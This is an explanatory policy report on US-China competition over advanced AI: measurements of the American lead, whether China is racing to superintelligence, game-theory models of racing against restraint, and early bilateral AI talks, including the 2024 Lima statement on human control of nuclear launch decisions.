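# Arms control, trade and exchange as ways to change US-China competition over advanced AI

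## The contest over advanced AI and the tools for restraining it

The United States and China are the two leading developers of advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day and their successors. Companies in both countries compete to build the strongest systems, and both governments treat the result as a matter of national power. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the American developer Anthropic, published an essay arguing that companies should slow the growth of their models' capabilities. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported the idea. President Trump rejected it the next day because "whoever wins AI wins" and he wanted to keep the American lead over China, according to Anews' *Trump opposes slowing down AI development amid competition with China* (2026).

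Slowing down may make everyone safer, but a country that slows alone loses ground to its rival. Arms control, trade terms, and exchanges of people and research can change what each side expects to gain or lose by holding back.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most economically and militarily relevant mental work as well as people can. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds people in almost every mental task. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence", or SI, to mean AI in general, so when officials claim to lead the world in superintelligence, they are referring to today's products.

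### What the two countries compete for

The United States and China compete most visibly to build the best AI model, the trained program behind a chatbot or a software agent. This takes specialised chips, electricity and skilled researchers, and the two countries have different shares of each.

The American strength is in chips, a business dominated by the California company Nvidia. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, interviewed in January 2026 for PolitiFact's *Is the U.S. ‘leading China by a lot’ in AI?*, saw a large American advantage in both the quality and the quantity of chips. The US government protects that advantage with export controls, although it has loosened them several times. China's strengths, by the same account, are its workforce and its power generation, which matters because data centres use so much electricity. A large share of the world's advanced chips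 comes from Taiwan, which ties the competition to the most dangerous territorial dispute between the two powers.

The two countries also compete for users. Most leading Chinese laboratories publish their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, so that anyone with enough hardware can run a copy. The leading American laboratories mostly keep theirs closed and sell access. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026) reports that the Chinese share of companies' usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models, rose from 4.5% in early 2025 to 63% in the first week of July 2026. Revenue has shifted more slowly. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* notes that closed providers took 96% of the revenue from models on OpenRouter between May and September 2025. Models that are free to download can also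 be hard to run. One recommended set-up for Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, uses 64 or more AI chips. A country short of chips can therefore publish an excellent model and still struggle to run it for large numbers of users.

The United States and China are competing over advanced AI for military as well as commercial reasons. According to *The Myth of the AI Race* in Foreign Affairs, the White House's 2025 action plan assumes that whichever country dominates AI will gain overwhelming economic, military and geopolitical advantages. Some strategists fear that a much more capable AI could cancel out an enemy's nuclear deterrent by locating its submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by running an impenetrable missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon doubts this because he thinks countermeasures would defeat even a superintelligence. *Superintelligence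 and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) sets out both views and adds that even an unfounded fear of a disarming strike could make a government quick to attack in a crisis.

A race to build advanced AI carries three dangers: a country may lose the race, the race may lead to war, or people may lose control of the AI because developers in a hurry spend less time making their systems safe. The last danger gives rivals a common interest, since neither government gains if the other's AI escapes control.

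### How large the American lead is

After his September 2026 summit with President Xi Jinping, Trump told reporters that the US lead over China in AI was at least a year, perhaps a year and a half, and that some people said two, according to the Bulgarian broadcaster Nova's *САЩ няма да намаляват скоростта на разработка на изкуствен интелект* (2026). He cited no measurement, and nearly all the published measurements are lower.

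Most of them express the gap as time. An analyst takes a new model, records its score on a set of standard tests (benchmarks), and looks up when a closed model first scored as well. The software engineer yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, writes this as

gap = D − T,

where D is the new model's release date and T is the earliest date on which any closed model had an equal or higher score. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese laboratory Z.ai, had a gap of 3.4 months in June 2026, because it matched OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Both scored about 51 on the index in question. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had by then reached 60, and the formula leaves open how long Z.ai would need to get there.

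Sebastian Raschka, a research engineer who specialises in language models, used the same approach in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). He tracked open-weight models from May 2024 to December 2026 using one fixed version of the scoring index, since the usual index changes too often to compare models from different years. He found that most major open models arrived two to six months behind closed ones. Head Topics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* puts the lag at 130 days for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which equalled Claude Fable 5.1 on release. By 3 December that last gap had grown to 93 days because no better open model had appeared. The top closed model then scored 368 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 337. The gap shrinks abruptly with each Chinese release and widens by a day every day in between, so a single measurement depends a good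 deal on its date.

*Open models lag closed models by 4 months*, from the research institute Epoch AI, smooths out short-term changes in the lag by averaging it over every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it takes the best open model available and finds the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The average lag is four months; an earlier Epoch AI calculation gave three. This method favours open models a little, because it counts a near miss within the margin of error as having caught up.

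In September 2026 Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, used another method to arrive at a gap of 4.4 months between open and closed models. It drew on data from METR, an organisation that rates models by the length of task, in human working time, that they complete half the time. Mozilla estimated that open models managed tasks of 8 to 12 hours about four months after closed models did. It also calculated that task length was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. At those rates, open models would eventually catch up. Tom's Hardware points out that Mozilla campaigns for open models and that its technology chief called the report partly advocacy.

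The choice of test matters more than any of these refinements. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks, eight private and nine public. Open models trailed by four to six months on the public benchmarks and by eight to ten months on the private ones, whose questions outsiders cannot see. The most likely explanation is that developers tune their models to tests they can read. If so, the longer lag more accurately reflects general ability.

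Expert estimates are similar. Volz and Metz (2026) reported in *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge*, on the eve of the September summit, that Western experts generally put the United States about six months ahead. In January, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had also said six months. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, said a Chinese company takes roughly six to 18 months to match the best new American model. Jensen Huang of Nvidia has put the gap at "nanoseconds", but Nvidia wants to sell chips in China and benefits if people believe that controls have failed.

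None of this quite refutes Trump, because the measurements cover only released models and miss any stronger system that an American company keeps for its own use. The measurements can also overstate the American lead. Raschka dates a model from the release of its weights, but Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 some days before it published them, as Mint's *America’s AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* reports. "Open" is also an imperfect stand-in for "Chinese", since the slowest model in Raschka's list, 175 days behind, came from Amazon. Still, the evidence on released models supports a lead of between two and ten months. A claim of a year or more has to rest on either the upper half of Sheehan's range or unpublished information.

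The length of America's lead affects its options for restraint. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that America should race hard because a healthy lead could later let it pause for extra safety work and still be ahead afterward. An 18-month lead leaves some room for that plan, but a five-month lead leaves very little, and a pause long enough to be useful would then probably need China's agreement.

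### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

Observers agree that China competes in AI but disagree about whether it is trying to reach superintelligence first and turn it into lasting dominance, which is what many people in Washington mean by "the race".

Rendall and colleagues think that the contest does not yet appear to be a race. They see none of the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and nothing in China's public words or conduct that looks like an attempt to beat the United States to superintelligence. They rely in part on Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, who has called the race story a dangerous fiction and holds that people tied to the United States built and promoted almost all of it. His *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* attributes the pursuit of AGI to American companies and describes Chinese strategy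 as long-term development. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on research he co-wrote, traces the story through newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings. One of its examples is the investor Marc Andreessen, who wrote in an essay against safety regulation that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance".

Xi's public statements fit this reading. In July 2026 he told a conference in Shanghai that AI development "should not be a solo performance by a single country", and he has since proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of emerging economies, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). It would be odd for a government that expected superintelligence to decide the balance of power to let its companies give their best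 models away.

There is also evidence on the other side, some of it from China. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, announced a roadmap to superintelligence and described AGI as only a stage on the way. Rendall and colleagues themselves cite an NBC News report from the following month on the growing talk of superintelligence in China. According to @IT, the state aims to lead in AI by 2030 and supports Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, partly through a fund of about $8 billion. Volz and Metz write that both sides regard the contest as decisive for military, technological and economic advantage. The Chinese laboratories are also very capable. Some Americans attribute their progress to distillation, or training one model on another's output, but the newsletter Interconnects judged that it explained at most a small part of the performance of Kimi K3, which came close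 to the best American models with far fewer resources.

Alibaba's roadmap shows that a large Chinese company wants superintelligence, or wants investors and customers to think so, but not that the Communist Party has adopted the aim. The goal of leading in AI by 2030 is official, but a country can lead through factories, hospitals and exports without superintelligence. The sceptics' case also has weaknesses. Much of it comes from one circle of researchers who cite one another, and the finding that American companies profit from the story of a race is little evidence about Beijing. Rendall and colleagues limit their claim to what China does in public, since a secret programme would be designed to leave few traces.

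On present evidence, China is competing hard for AI capability and markets, and some of its companies aim to build superintelligence, but there is no proof that the state is trying to get there first. If Chinese leaders come to believe that Washington is racing for dominance, they may feel they have to race too, whatever they intended before.

### Treaties, understandings and unilateral policies

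Arms control is an agreement between rivals to limit the building, holding or use of a military capability. Unlike disarmament, it may let the parties keep their weapons, and even add to them, as long as the result leaves both more secure. Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping the agreement. Arms control is harder to apply to AI because the same model can write software for a bank and plan a cyberattack, and because inspectors can't count a model's capabilities the way they count missiles.

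Governments can restrain themselves with different degrees of commitment. A binding treaty creates duties under international law. It usually needs ratification at home (in the United States, the consent of two-thirds of the Senate), and a breach gives the other party legal grounds to respond. A political understanding is a public or private statement of what governments intend to do. It can be reached within days, and a party that abandons it damages only its reputation. A unilateral policy, such as an export control or a domestic safety rule, is one government's own decision, which it can reverse on its own. Governments sometimes keep to limits that do not legally bind them. The United States never ratified the second Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty, which it signed with the Soviet Union in 1979, yet both countries largely kept to its limits for years.

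Several instruments could bear on the AI competition:

- Official talks and incident channels let one government warn the other of a serious AI accident or attack before anyone mistakes it for something else.
- Exchanges of students, scientists and safety research spread methods of keeping AI under control, and give each side a better idea of what the other believes.
- Trade terms can reward restraint with chips, minerals or market access, or punish its absence by withholding them.
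- Limits on AI itself would cap how much computing power a developer may use, or forbid certain kinds of system.
- Verification measures, from satellite images to inspections of data centres, would let each side trust such limits without having to trust the other's word.

Only the mildest of these has made official progress. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two governments agreed at their September summit to set up a channel for AI incidents, but that the meeting produced no major breakthroughs. As of December 2026, the United States and China have no binding treaty on AI. Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) connects this position to his fear of being held back against China.

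## How the payoffs push both countries to race

Trump's fear that global rules would hold America back against China is a claim about payoffs, meaning what a country expects to gain or lose from the combination of its own choice and its rival's. In game theory, the mathematics of such choices, a Nash equilibrium is a combination in which neither side would want to change its own choice alone. If mutual restraint is an equilibrium, an agreement to slow down can hold as long as each country expects the other to keep it. If mutual restraint is not an equilibrium, each country will want to cheat even when its rival complies.

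### The prize against the danger

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study from the American research organisation RAND, reduced the race to a choice between two speeds. Two countries each decide once, at the same moment, whether to develop AI at a baseline pace or to accelerate by taking resources away from reducing risk. One of them then develops AGI. Keeping to the baseline is restraint, and accelerating is racing. The outcome depends on four quantities:

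- A is the payoff to the country that develops AGI first.
- B is the payoff to the country that comes second, which still gains something by adopting the technology.
- c is a cost that both countries bear if either of them races. It covers loss of control, misuse and war between great powers.
- x is the chance that a country which holds back still finishes first when its rival races. It lies between 0 and 0.5.

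Countries moving at the same speed have an even chance of finishing first, while a country that races alone finishes first with probability 1 − x. Weighting A and B by these chances gives the expected payoffs. The table shows them for A = 10, B = 4 and x = 0.3. These values are illustrative, since nobody has measured any of the four quantities.

| Own choice | Rival's choice | Expected payoff | If c = 1 | If c = 2 |
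|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrain | Restrain | (A + B)/2 | 7 | 7 |
| Race | Restrain | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 7.2 | 6.2 |
| Restrain | Race | xA + (1 − x)B − c | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| Race | Race | (A + B)/2 − c | 6 | 5 |

When c is 1, racing gives a country a higher payoff whatever its rival does: 7.2 rather than 7 if the rival holds back, and 6 rather than 4.8 if the rival races. Both countries therefore race and get 6 each, though each would get 7 if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at RAND in 1950.

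When c is 2, a country still does better by racing if its rival races, but racing against a restrained rival now gives it a payoff of 6.2 instead of 7. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria. Game theorists call this a coordination game, a trust dilemma or a stag hunt. "Stag hunt" comes from Rousseau's parable of hunters who can catch a stag only together, though each can catch a rabbit alone.

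The dividing line between the two games depends on

G = (0.5 − x)(A − B),

which is the expected gain from racing alone, before subtracting the shared cost. If G is greater than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If G is smaller, it is a coordination game. In the example G is 0.2 × 6 = 1.2, which lies between the two values of c.

A prisoner's dilemma can turn into a coordination game even if neither country becomes more afraid of AI. If B rises from 4 to 8 while c stays at 1, G falls to 0.4, and the payoff is 9 for mutual restraint and 8.4 for racing alone. Raising x from 0.3 to 0.4, with B back at 4, has a similar effect because a country that races alone gets less of a head start. G falls to 0.6, and the payoff is 7 for mutual restraint and 6.6 for racing alone. A belief that the winner takes everything makes restraint harder to sustain. If B is zero, G rises to 2, and restraint can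 hold only if c is greater than 2. The White House's 2025 action plan assumes that the leader in AI will gain overwhelming advantages, which implies a gap of this kind between A and B.

### How sure each side must be of the other

Mutual restraint can be an equilibrium and still fail to happen. In the example with c = 2, a country that restrains while its rival races gets 3.8, the worst payoff available, so it needs some confidence that its rival will also restrain before it takes that risk.

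Abraham and colleagues do not calculate how much, but the figure follows from their matrix. Let q be the probability that the rival restrains. Racing brings a country an expected G whatever the rival does. Restraint saves it c, but only if the rival restrains too, since one racer is enough to impose the cost on both. Restraint is therefore the best reply only if qc is at least G, or

q ≥ G/c.

With G at 1.2 and c at 2, a country will hold back only if it thinks its rival is at least 60% likely to do the same. At 50%, restraint has an expected payoff of 5.4 and racing 5.6, so the country races. At 70%, restraint has the higher expected payoff, at 6.04 against 5.84. If c is 4, the threshold falls to 30%. If c is 1, the country races however confident it is that its rival will hold back, because G/c is greater than one.

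Two governments that agree entirely about the danger can therefore still race, because each expects the other to. Better evidence of what the rival is doing can help here, but it can't sustain an agreement when G exceeds c, because a government would then race even if it could completely verify its rival's restraint.

### When the race takes many rounds

The most obvious weakness of this game is that it happens only once, whereas governments revise their AI policies all the time. Abraham and colleagues therefore added a second version played in rounds. With probability p, AGI does not arrive in a given round, and each country instead collects an interim return, meaning the benefit of ordinary progress in AI. In the simplest case each country picks a speed and keeps to it until AGI arrives. Mutual restraint is then an equilibrium if

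((1 − p)/p)(G − c) < M − L,

where M is the interim return to each country under mutual restraint and L is the return to a country racing alone.

Suppose p is 0.9, so that AGI takes ten rounds to arrive on average. If c is 1, which makes the one-shot game a prisoner's dilemma, the left side is only about 0.02. Restraint then holds if its payoff per round is slightly higher than that of racing alone, and trade terms might make up the difference. If p is 0.5, the payoff from restraint has to be 0.2 higher per round. Rewarding restraint before AGI arrives therefore works much better while both governments think AGI is distant than once they think it is close.

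Countries can also react to each other. Under a grim trigger strategy, both hold back until one races, and then both race permanently. The country that cheats gets a head start for only one round, but its cheating makes it certain that both will eventually bear the shared cost. If interim returns don't depend on what either country does, the condition for restraint in the RAND equations simplifies to c > (1 − p)G. At p = 0.9 and G = 1.2, c only has to exceed 0.12, compared with 1.2 in the one-shot game. Repetition therefore makes restraint much easier to sustain, provided each country notices cheating within a round.

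That proviso matters a great deal in the more realistic model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). Two developers can each change speed at any moment, from a complete pause to a maximum of one, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, below one. Whenever the more capable developer is ahead of safety knowledge, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

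The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is, which Fudenberg and Koh measure with a single number, the effective hazard. They compare it with two cutoffs, (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, where g is the rate at which safety knowledge advances, α is the rate at which a developer's own progress raises its profit, and β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. Below the first cutoff, the developers can't sustain pacing, which means keeping their progress in line with safety. Between the two, both racing and pacing are equilibria, as in a coordination game. Above the second, perpetual racing is no longer an equilibrium, because the leader gains by slowing down even if its rival never will. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Raising g to 0.9 lowers them to 0.1 and 0.2, so faster safety research lets developers sustain pacing at a lower hazard.

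Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. A developer that can hide a new model for a time before deploying it can build a lead before its rival responds. In much of the middle range, pacing then lasts only if the delay before deployment is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh model profit-making companies, though they think their results might also apply to the United States and China. Governments can probably hide more than companies can, and for longer.

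Faster detection does not always help, however. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh studied developers who suspect that their rival may never stop, whatever the danger. They found that faster detection can at first make things worse when trust is moderate. Each developer would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped than stop first, and faster detection makes waiting more attractive. Early stopping becomes an equilibrium again only when detection is fast enough. Partial transparency could therefore leave the two countries worse off than either very little transparency or a great deal of it.

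### What a lead does to the temptation

The RAND model treats the two countries as equals, which they are not. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which began this literature, models teams that differ in skill. Each team decides how much safety to give up for speed. Each also has a level of enmity, which is zero if it doesn't mind who wins and one if it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

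When teams know neither their own skill nor their rivals', each team's safety level equals the importance of skill divided by the product of enmity and the number of teams, up to a maximum of one. If the importance of skill is one, two teams at full enmity each choose a safety level of 0.5, which means a 50% chance of disaster. Halving the enmity cuts that risk to zero, while having five teams at full enmity raises it to 80%. If two teams at full enmity learn each other's skill, the risk rises from 50% to 67%, because they cut corners when they find they are close in skill.

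This last result concerns a different kind of knowledge from the case for openness, which it seems to contradict. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams learn how capable their rivals are and then choose once, while the developers in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* learn what their rivals are doing and can respond.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, applied this approach to a moratorium on superintelligence. Two of the seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for one. A frontrunner and a laggard each choose to pause or to race. Winning safely is worth 1 and losing safely 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. A racing winner keeps control with probability s, which the paper sets at 0.85. Losing control costs both countries K (C in the paper). The frontrunner has a lead of Δ, and σ measures how uncertain the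 outcome is. If both make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability

P = 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)).

Racing against a paused rival improves a country's odds by an amount that depends on b = (1 − s)/σ, which the paper writes as B. A mutual pause is stable if neither country wants to break it. The laggard always has the stronger temptation, so its threshold decides the matter:

K ≥ (W/(1 − s))(1 − exp(−b))P − 1.

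If W = 1, so that the loser gets nothing, and σ = 0.1, a mutual pause at parity is stable once K exceeds about 1.6, meaning that losing control is more than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If W falls to 0.7, the threshold drops to about 0.8. As with raising B in the RAND model, restraint is easier when coming second is less bad.

The frontrunner has another threshold, above which it will pause even if the laggard races:

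K ≥ (sW/(1 − s))(exp(b) − 1)(1 − P) − 1.

The two thresholds produce four situations. In what Roussel and colleagues call Preemption, a mutual race is the only stable outcome. In Trust, a mutual race and a mutual pause are both stable. In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races. In Safe Harmony, both countries pause and neither would be drawn into a race. At parity, Safe Harmony begins when K reaches about 8.9.

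The paper says the pull towards racing is strongest when the countries are near parity, but under its own formulas the pull is strongest elsewhere. The table shows the results of those formulas for W = 1 and σ = 0.1.

| Frontrunner's lead | Its chance of winning if both choose alike | Racing is the only stable outcome if K is below | A mutual pause is stable if K is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.6 | 1.6 |
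| 0.1 | 73% | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 0.13 | 79% | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| 0.2 | 88% | 1.4 | 3.6 |
| 0.3 | 95% | never | 3.9 |

The race-only range is almost twice as wide at a lead of 0.13 as at parity, even though the frontrunner then has a 79% chance of winning. The difference comes from the laggard, whose chance of winning rises from 21% to 55% if it races while the frontrunner pauses. Since the laggard causes a disaster only if it wins, it also takes on less risk than an equal would. Beyond a lead of 0.13, the frontrunner becomes confident enough to pause alone, but the laggard keeps racing.

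In the model, a larger American lead makes a joint slowdown harder, because the threshold for a mutual pause rises as the lead grows. Aschenbrenner's plan to race ahead and then use the lead to work on safety corresponds to Subversion, in which the frontrunner's pause does nothing to stop its rival. The model's lead isn't measured in time, so nobody can say where a gap of two to ten months belongs in the table. But a modest lead describes the present contest better than parity or dominance does.

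One country always wins in the model's formulas, which limits what the model can show about a moratorium. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but because a winner is guaranteed, σ measures luck. Even a mutual pause ends with one country building superintelligence safely and gaining the advantage. The paper therefore analyses a slower and safer race, and a ban under which nobody builds superintelligence would have different payoffs.

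Roussel and colleagues also argue that the perceived cost of losing control is rising, which would bring a stable pause closer. They cite a 2023 open letter with more than 30,000 signatures, American opinion polls and the government safety institutes founded from 2023 onwards. Most of this evidence comes from researchers and the public in Western countries, so it is a poor guide to the value Xi or Trump would give K. Trump's response to the proposed slowdown in September 2026 suggests that his value is low.

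### Prisoner's dilemma or coordination game

Whether the real contest is a prisoner's dilemma is disputed, and the answer determines whether an agreement could sustain itself. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) makes the case that it is one, treating a country's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. A country that slows down for safety loses ground immediately, while the danger from a badly controlled AI lies in the future, so each side cuts safety to the minimum. This conclusion follows from the definition of security, which has no term for a catastrophe that hurts both sides. Leaving out that term is equivalent to setting c to zero in the RAND model, which means G always exceeds c.

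*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also from RAND, begins with a bleaker prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation would give the United States and China the highest economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is for each to sabotage the other. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that might come from an AGI breakthrough, repeated play and the option of a preemptive strike, and each addition makes the rivalry less stable. Repeated play, which encourages restraint in Abraham and colleagues' version, is therefore not enough by itself. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root adds a final element, a risk of misuse, loss of control or proliferation that accumulates over time.

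The main argument for the coordination game comes from *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), named after proposals for an American superintelligence programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. These proposals assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and put survival first. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions but argue that they make racing disastrous, for three reasons.

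The first danger is war, because a rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has reason to attack the project before it succeeds. The racing country avoids this danger only if its rival doesn't understand what superintelligence means, the project stays hidden, or the rival still expects to win. If the rival doesn't understand, there would be no reason to race. A project of that size is unlikely to stay hidden. If the rival still expects to win, the race is too close to leave time for safety.

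The second reason is loss of control. AI would give a decisive advantage only if its capabilities grew extremely fast, which is also when methods of controlling it are most likely to fail. The third is that whoever controlled such a system could overpower institutions at home as easily as enemies abroad, so an American victory might end the liberal democracy it was supposed to protect.

If these dangers are large, each country prefers mutual restraint to racing alone, and the game is a trust dilemma. In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, a country gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it alone holds back. With those payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 11% likely to do the same. This supports their claim that verification could make cooperation possible even if it is far from perfect.

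In another, much less encouraging example from the paper, the United States is 90% sure that it could control a superintelligence and sees a 20% chance that China will build one if America does not. It regards Chinese dominance as no better than loss of control, so it builds, accepting a 10% risk of disaster to avoid a 20% one. It would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China would too. The confidence needed ranges from 11% to 90% in the paper's examples, depending on how dangerous racing is and how bad it would be to come second.

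Another weakness is that the argument applies only to people who share its assumptions. A government that expects AI to bring large but gradual gains has less to fear from a race, and its c may well be lower than its G. Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, start from this milder view and conclude that the game is a stag hunt. They argue that both countries can gain from cooperation because one country's use of an AI model doesn't stop another from using it. This is a good reason to think B is high for commercial AI, but a weaker one for military AI, where one side's advantage is by definition the other's disadvantage.

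*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, models how likely doom must be for restraint to make sense. It responds to Hunter Ash, a defender of racing who put the threshold well above 50%. In the model, the threshold depends on how bad doom is compared with how good winning is. If doom is as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50%, close to Ash's figure. If doom is nine times as bad, it is 10%, and both Amodei and Elon Musk, the founder of the AI company xAI, have put the chance of doom at least that high. How bad it would be to lose the race doesn't affect the threshold, because mutual restraint in the model means that nobody builds superintelligence, so nobody loses. It does affect how much each side needs to trust the other.

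In a simplified version of the AI race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), unsafe development is the only equilibrium if the maximum risk of disaster is below about 51%. Between about 51% and 92%, safe and unsafe development are both equilibria, and above that, only safe development is. These thresholds are high because players lose only their winnings in a disaster. They would be much lower for a government that considers human extinction far worse than winning nothing.

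*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) is the most direct challenge to the hopeful models. Tan objects that Abraham and colleagues describe a choice made before the race begins. Once the race is under way, each country assumes that its rival will deploy AGI if it does not, so it would bear the cost of a catastrophe either way. Suppose that safe AGI is worth 5 to the country that deploys it first and nothing to the other, deploying it costs 1, the chance that it is safe is 50%, and a catastrophe costs each side 10. Deploying first has an expected payoff of −3.5 and coming second −5. A country therefore deploys first even though it expects to be worse off than if AGI did not exist. Doubling the cost of catastrophe lowers both payoffs by 5, so the choice stays the same.

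Tan presents this as a counter-argument, but it is a special case of the RAND matrix. If the rival is certain to race, q is zero, so qc can't reach G however large c is. The two models differ on whether either country can still believe in the other's restraint, which is a political question. Tan also assumes that one country's restraint does nothing to reduce the danger from the other. If two hurried projects are riskier than one, or if the leading country takes more care when no one is close behind, holding back has some value even against a rival that races.

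The prize can still be changed during the race. If the loser gets 40% of it in the same example, deploying first has a payoff of −4.5 and waiting has a payoff of −4, so each country prefers to wait. Tan's other remedy is to make the developer liable for harm, but between states this would require a court that both obeyed.

Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma therefore depends on what governments believe about c and G, not on AI itself. Racing is rational for a leader who thinks that "whoever wins AI wins" and gives little weight to loss of control. Nothing in the published models suggests that such a leader would stop racing merely because China promised to.

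### Unequal fears and divided governments

Most of these models assume that both countries see the same dangers and prizes. Suppose instead that G is 1.2 for both, but the United States puts c at 1 and China puts it at 2. The United States will race whatever China does. China would hold back if the United States did, but it can see that the United States won't, so it races too. The less worried government determines whether both race, so raising concern in only one country achieves little.

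The incentive to race can grow when each country trusts its own AGI more than its rival's. In Tan's example, if each side believes that its own AGI has a 60% chance of being safe and its rival's only 50%, the advantage of deploying first doubles from 1.5 to 3. If the harm from a catastrophe is 20 instead of 10, the advantage grows to 4. With these beliefs, a greater danger strengthens the incentive to race, because each side thinks that it is protecting the world from the other's carelessness. Joint safety research might reduce this effect by showing each country how careful the other is.

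Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum add in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that the benefits of winning may be smaller than advocates of racing suppose, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. In the terms of the RAND model, Washington may be overestimating A − B, and it partly controls q. A public campaign to win whatever the consequences lowers China's estimate of q, which makes China less likely to hold back.

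Treating each state as a single actor is another simplification. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American president answers to a four-year electoral cycle, which can reward choices that harm the country in the long run. In September 2026, company heads supported a slowdown and the president refused it, which also fits the single-actor assumption poorly. The models can account for some of this if A, B and c stand for gains and losses as the people in charge see them, but domestic politics can then change the payoffs even when the technology and the rival stay the same.

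### Which instruments move which quantities

Arms control, trade and exchange can each change a different part of this calculation. If shared safety methods make a hurried AGI less dangerous, they lower c and make racing more tempting. Fudenberg and Koh's result is more hopeful, because in their model better safety knowledge lets cautious developers move faster without extra risk.

| Instrument | Quantity it could move | What could go wrong |
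|---|---|---|
| Official talks and incident channels | Raise q; bring the two estimates of c closer together | Talks cannot help while G exceeds c |
| Exchanges of people and safety research | Raise the perceived c; correct each side's belief that only its own AI is safe | Safer methods may lower the actual c |
| Trade terms and shared benefits | Raise B; raise the interim return to restraint | Interim rewards lose force as AGI approaches |
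| Limits on computing power | Raise x, by shrinking the head start from racing | A hidden project keeps its head start |
| Verification | Raise q; shorten the time that cheating stays hidden | Partial transparency may encourage each side to wait for the other |

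## Official talks, incident channels and human control of military AI

Talking is the easiest way for one government to change what another expects of it. The United States and China have opened official talks on AI twice, under President Joe Biden in 2024 and under Trump in 2026. The talks have produced a dialogue, a promised warning channel and two understandings about human control of weapons, but no limit on AI development.

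### Geneva and Lima, 2024

In November 2023 the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold formal talks on the risks and opportunities of AI, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024. The results were modest, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025).

In a Brookings Institution commentary, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) blame a mismatch between the delegations. Washington sent technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department. Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials, and the conversation drifted into politics and trade. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* attributes this to different aims. China saw the talks, like earlier ones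 on climate, as a way to steady the whole relationship, while the Americans wanted a specialised channel for AI safety and security. Afterwards, the White House said it had raised China's misuse of AI, and Beijing said it had objected to American restrictions on Chinese technology.

The two sides never held a second round. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that the channel did not continue under the next US administration, mainly because of how Washington had staffed it.

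Biden and Xi achieved a more lasting result in Lima, Peru, in November 2024, when they affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments included the point in their written accounts of the meeting. This wording covers only the final decision, so an AI system could still interpret radar warnings, pick targets or recommend a launch, and a leader who accepted its advice within minutes would be complying with the statement. Neither government offered the other a way to check that humans keep this control.

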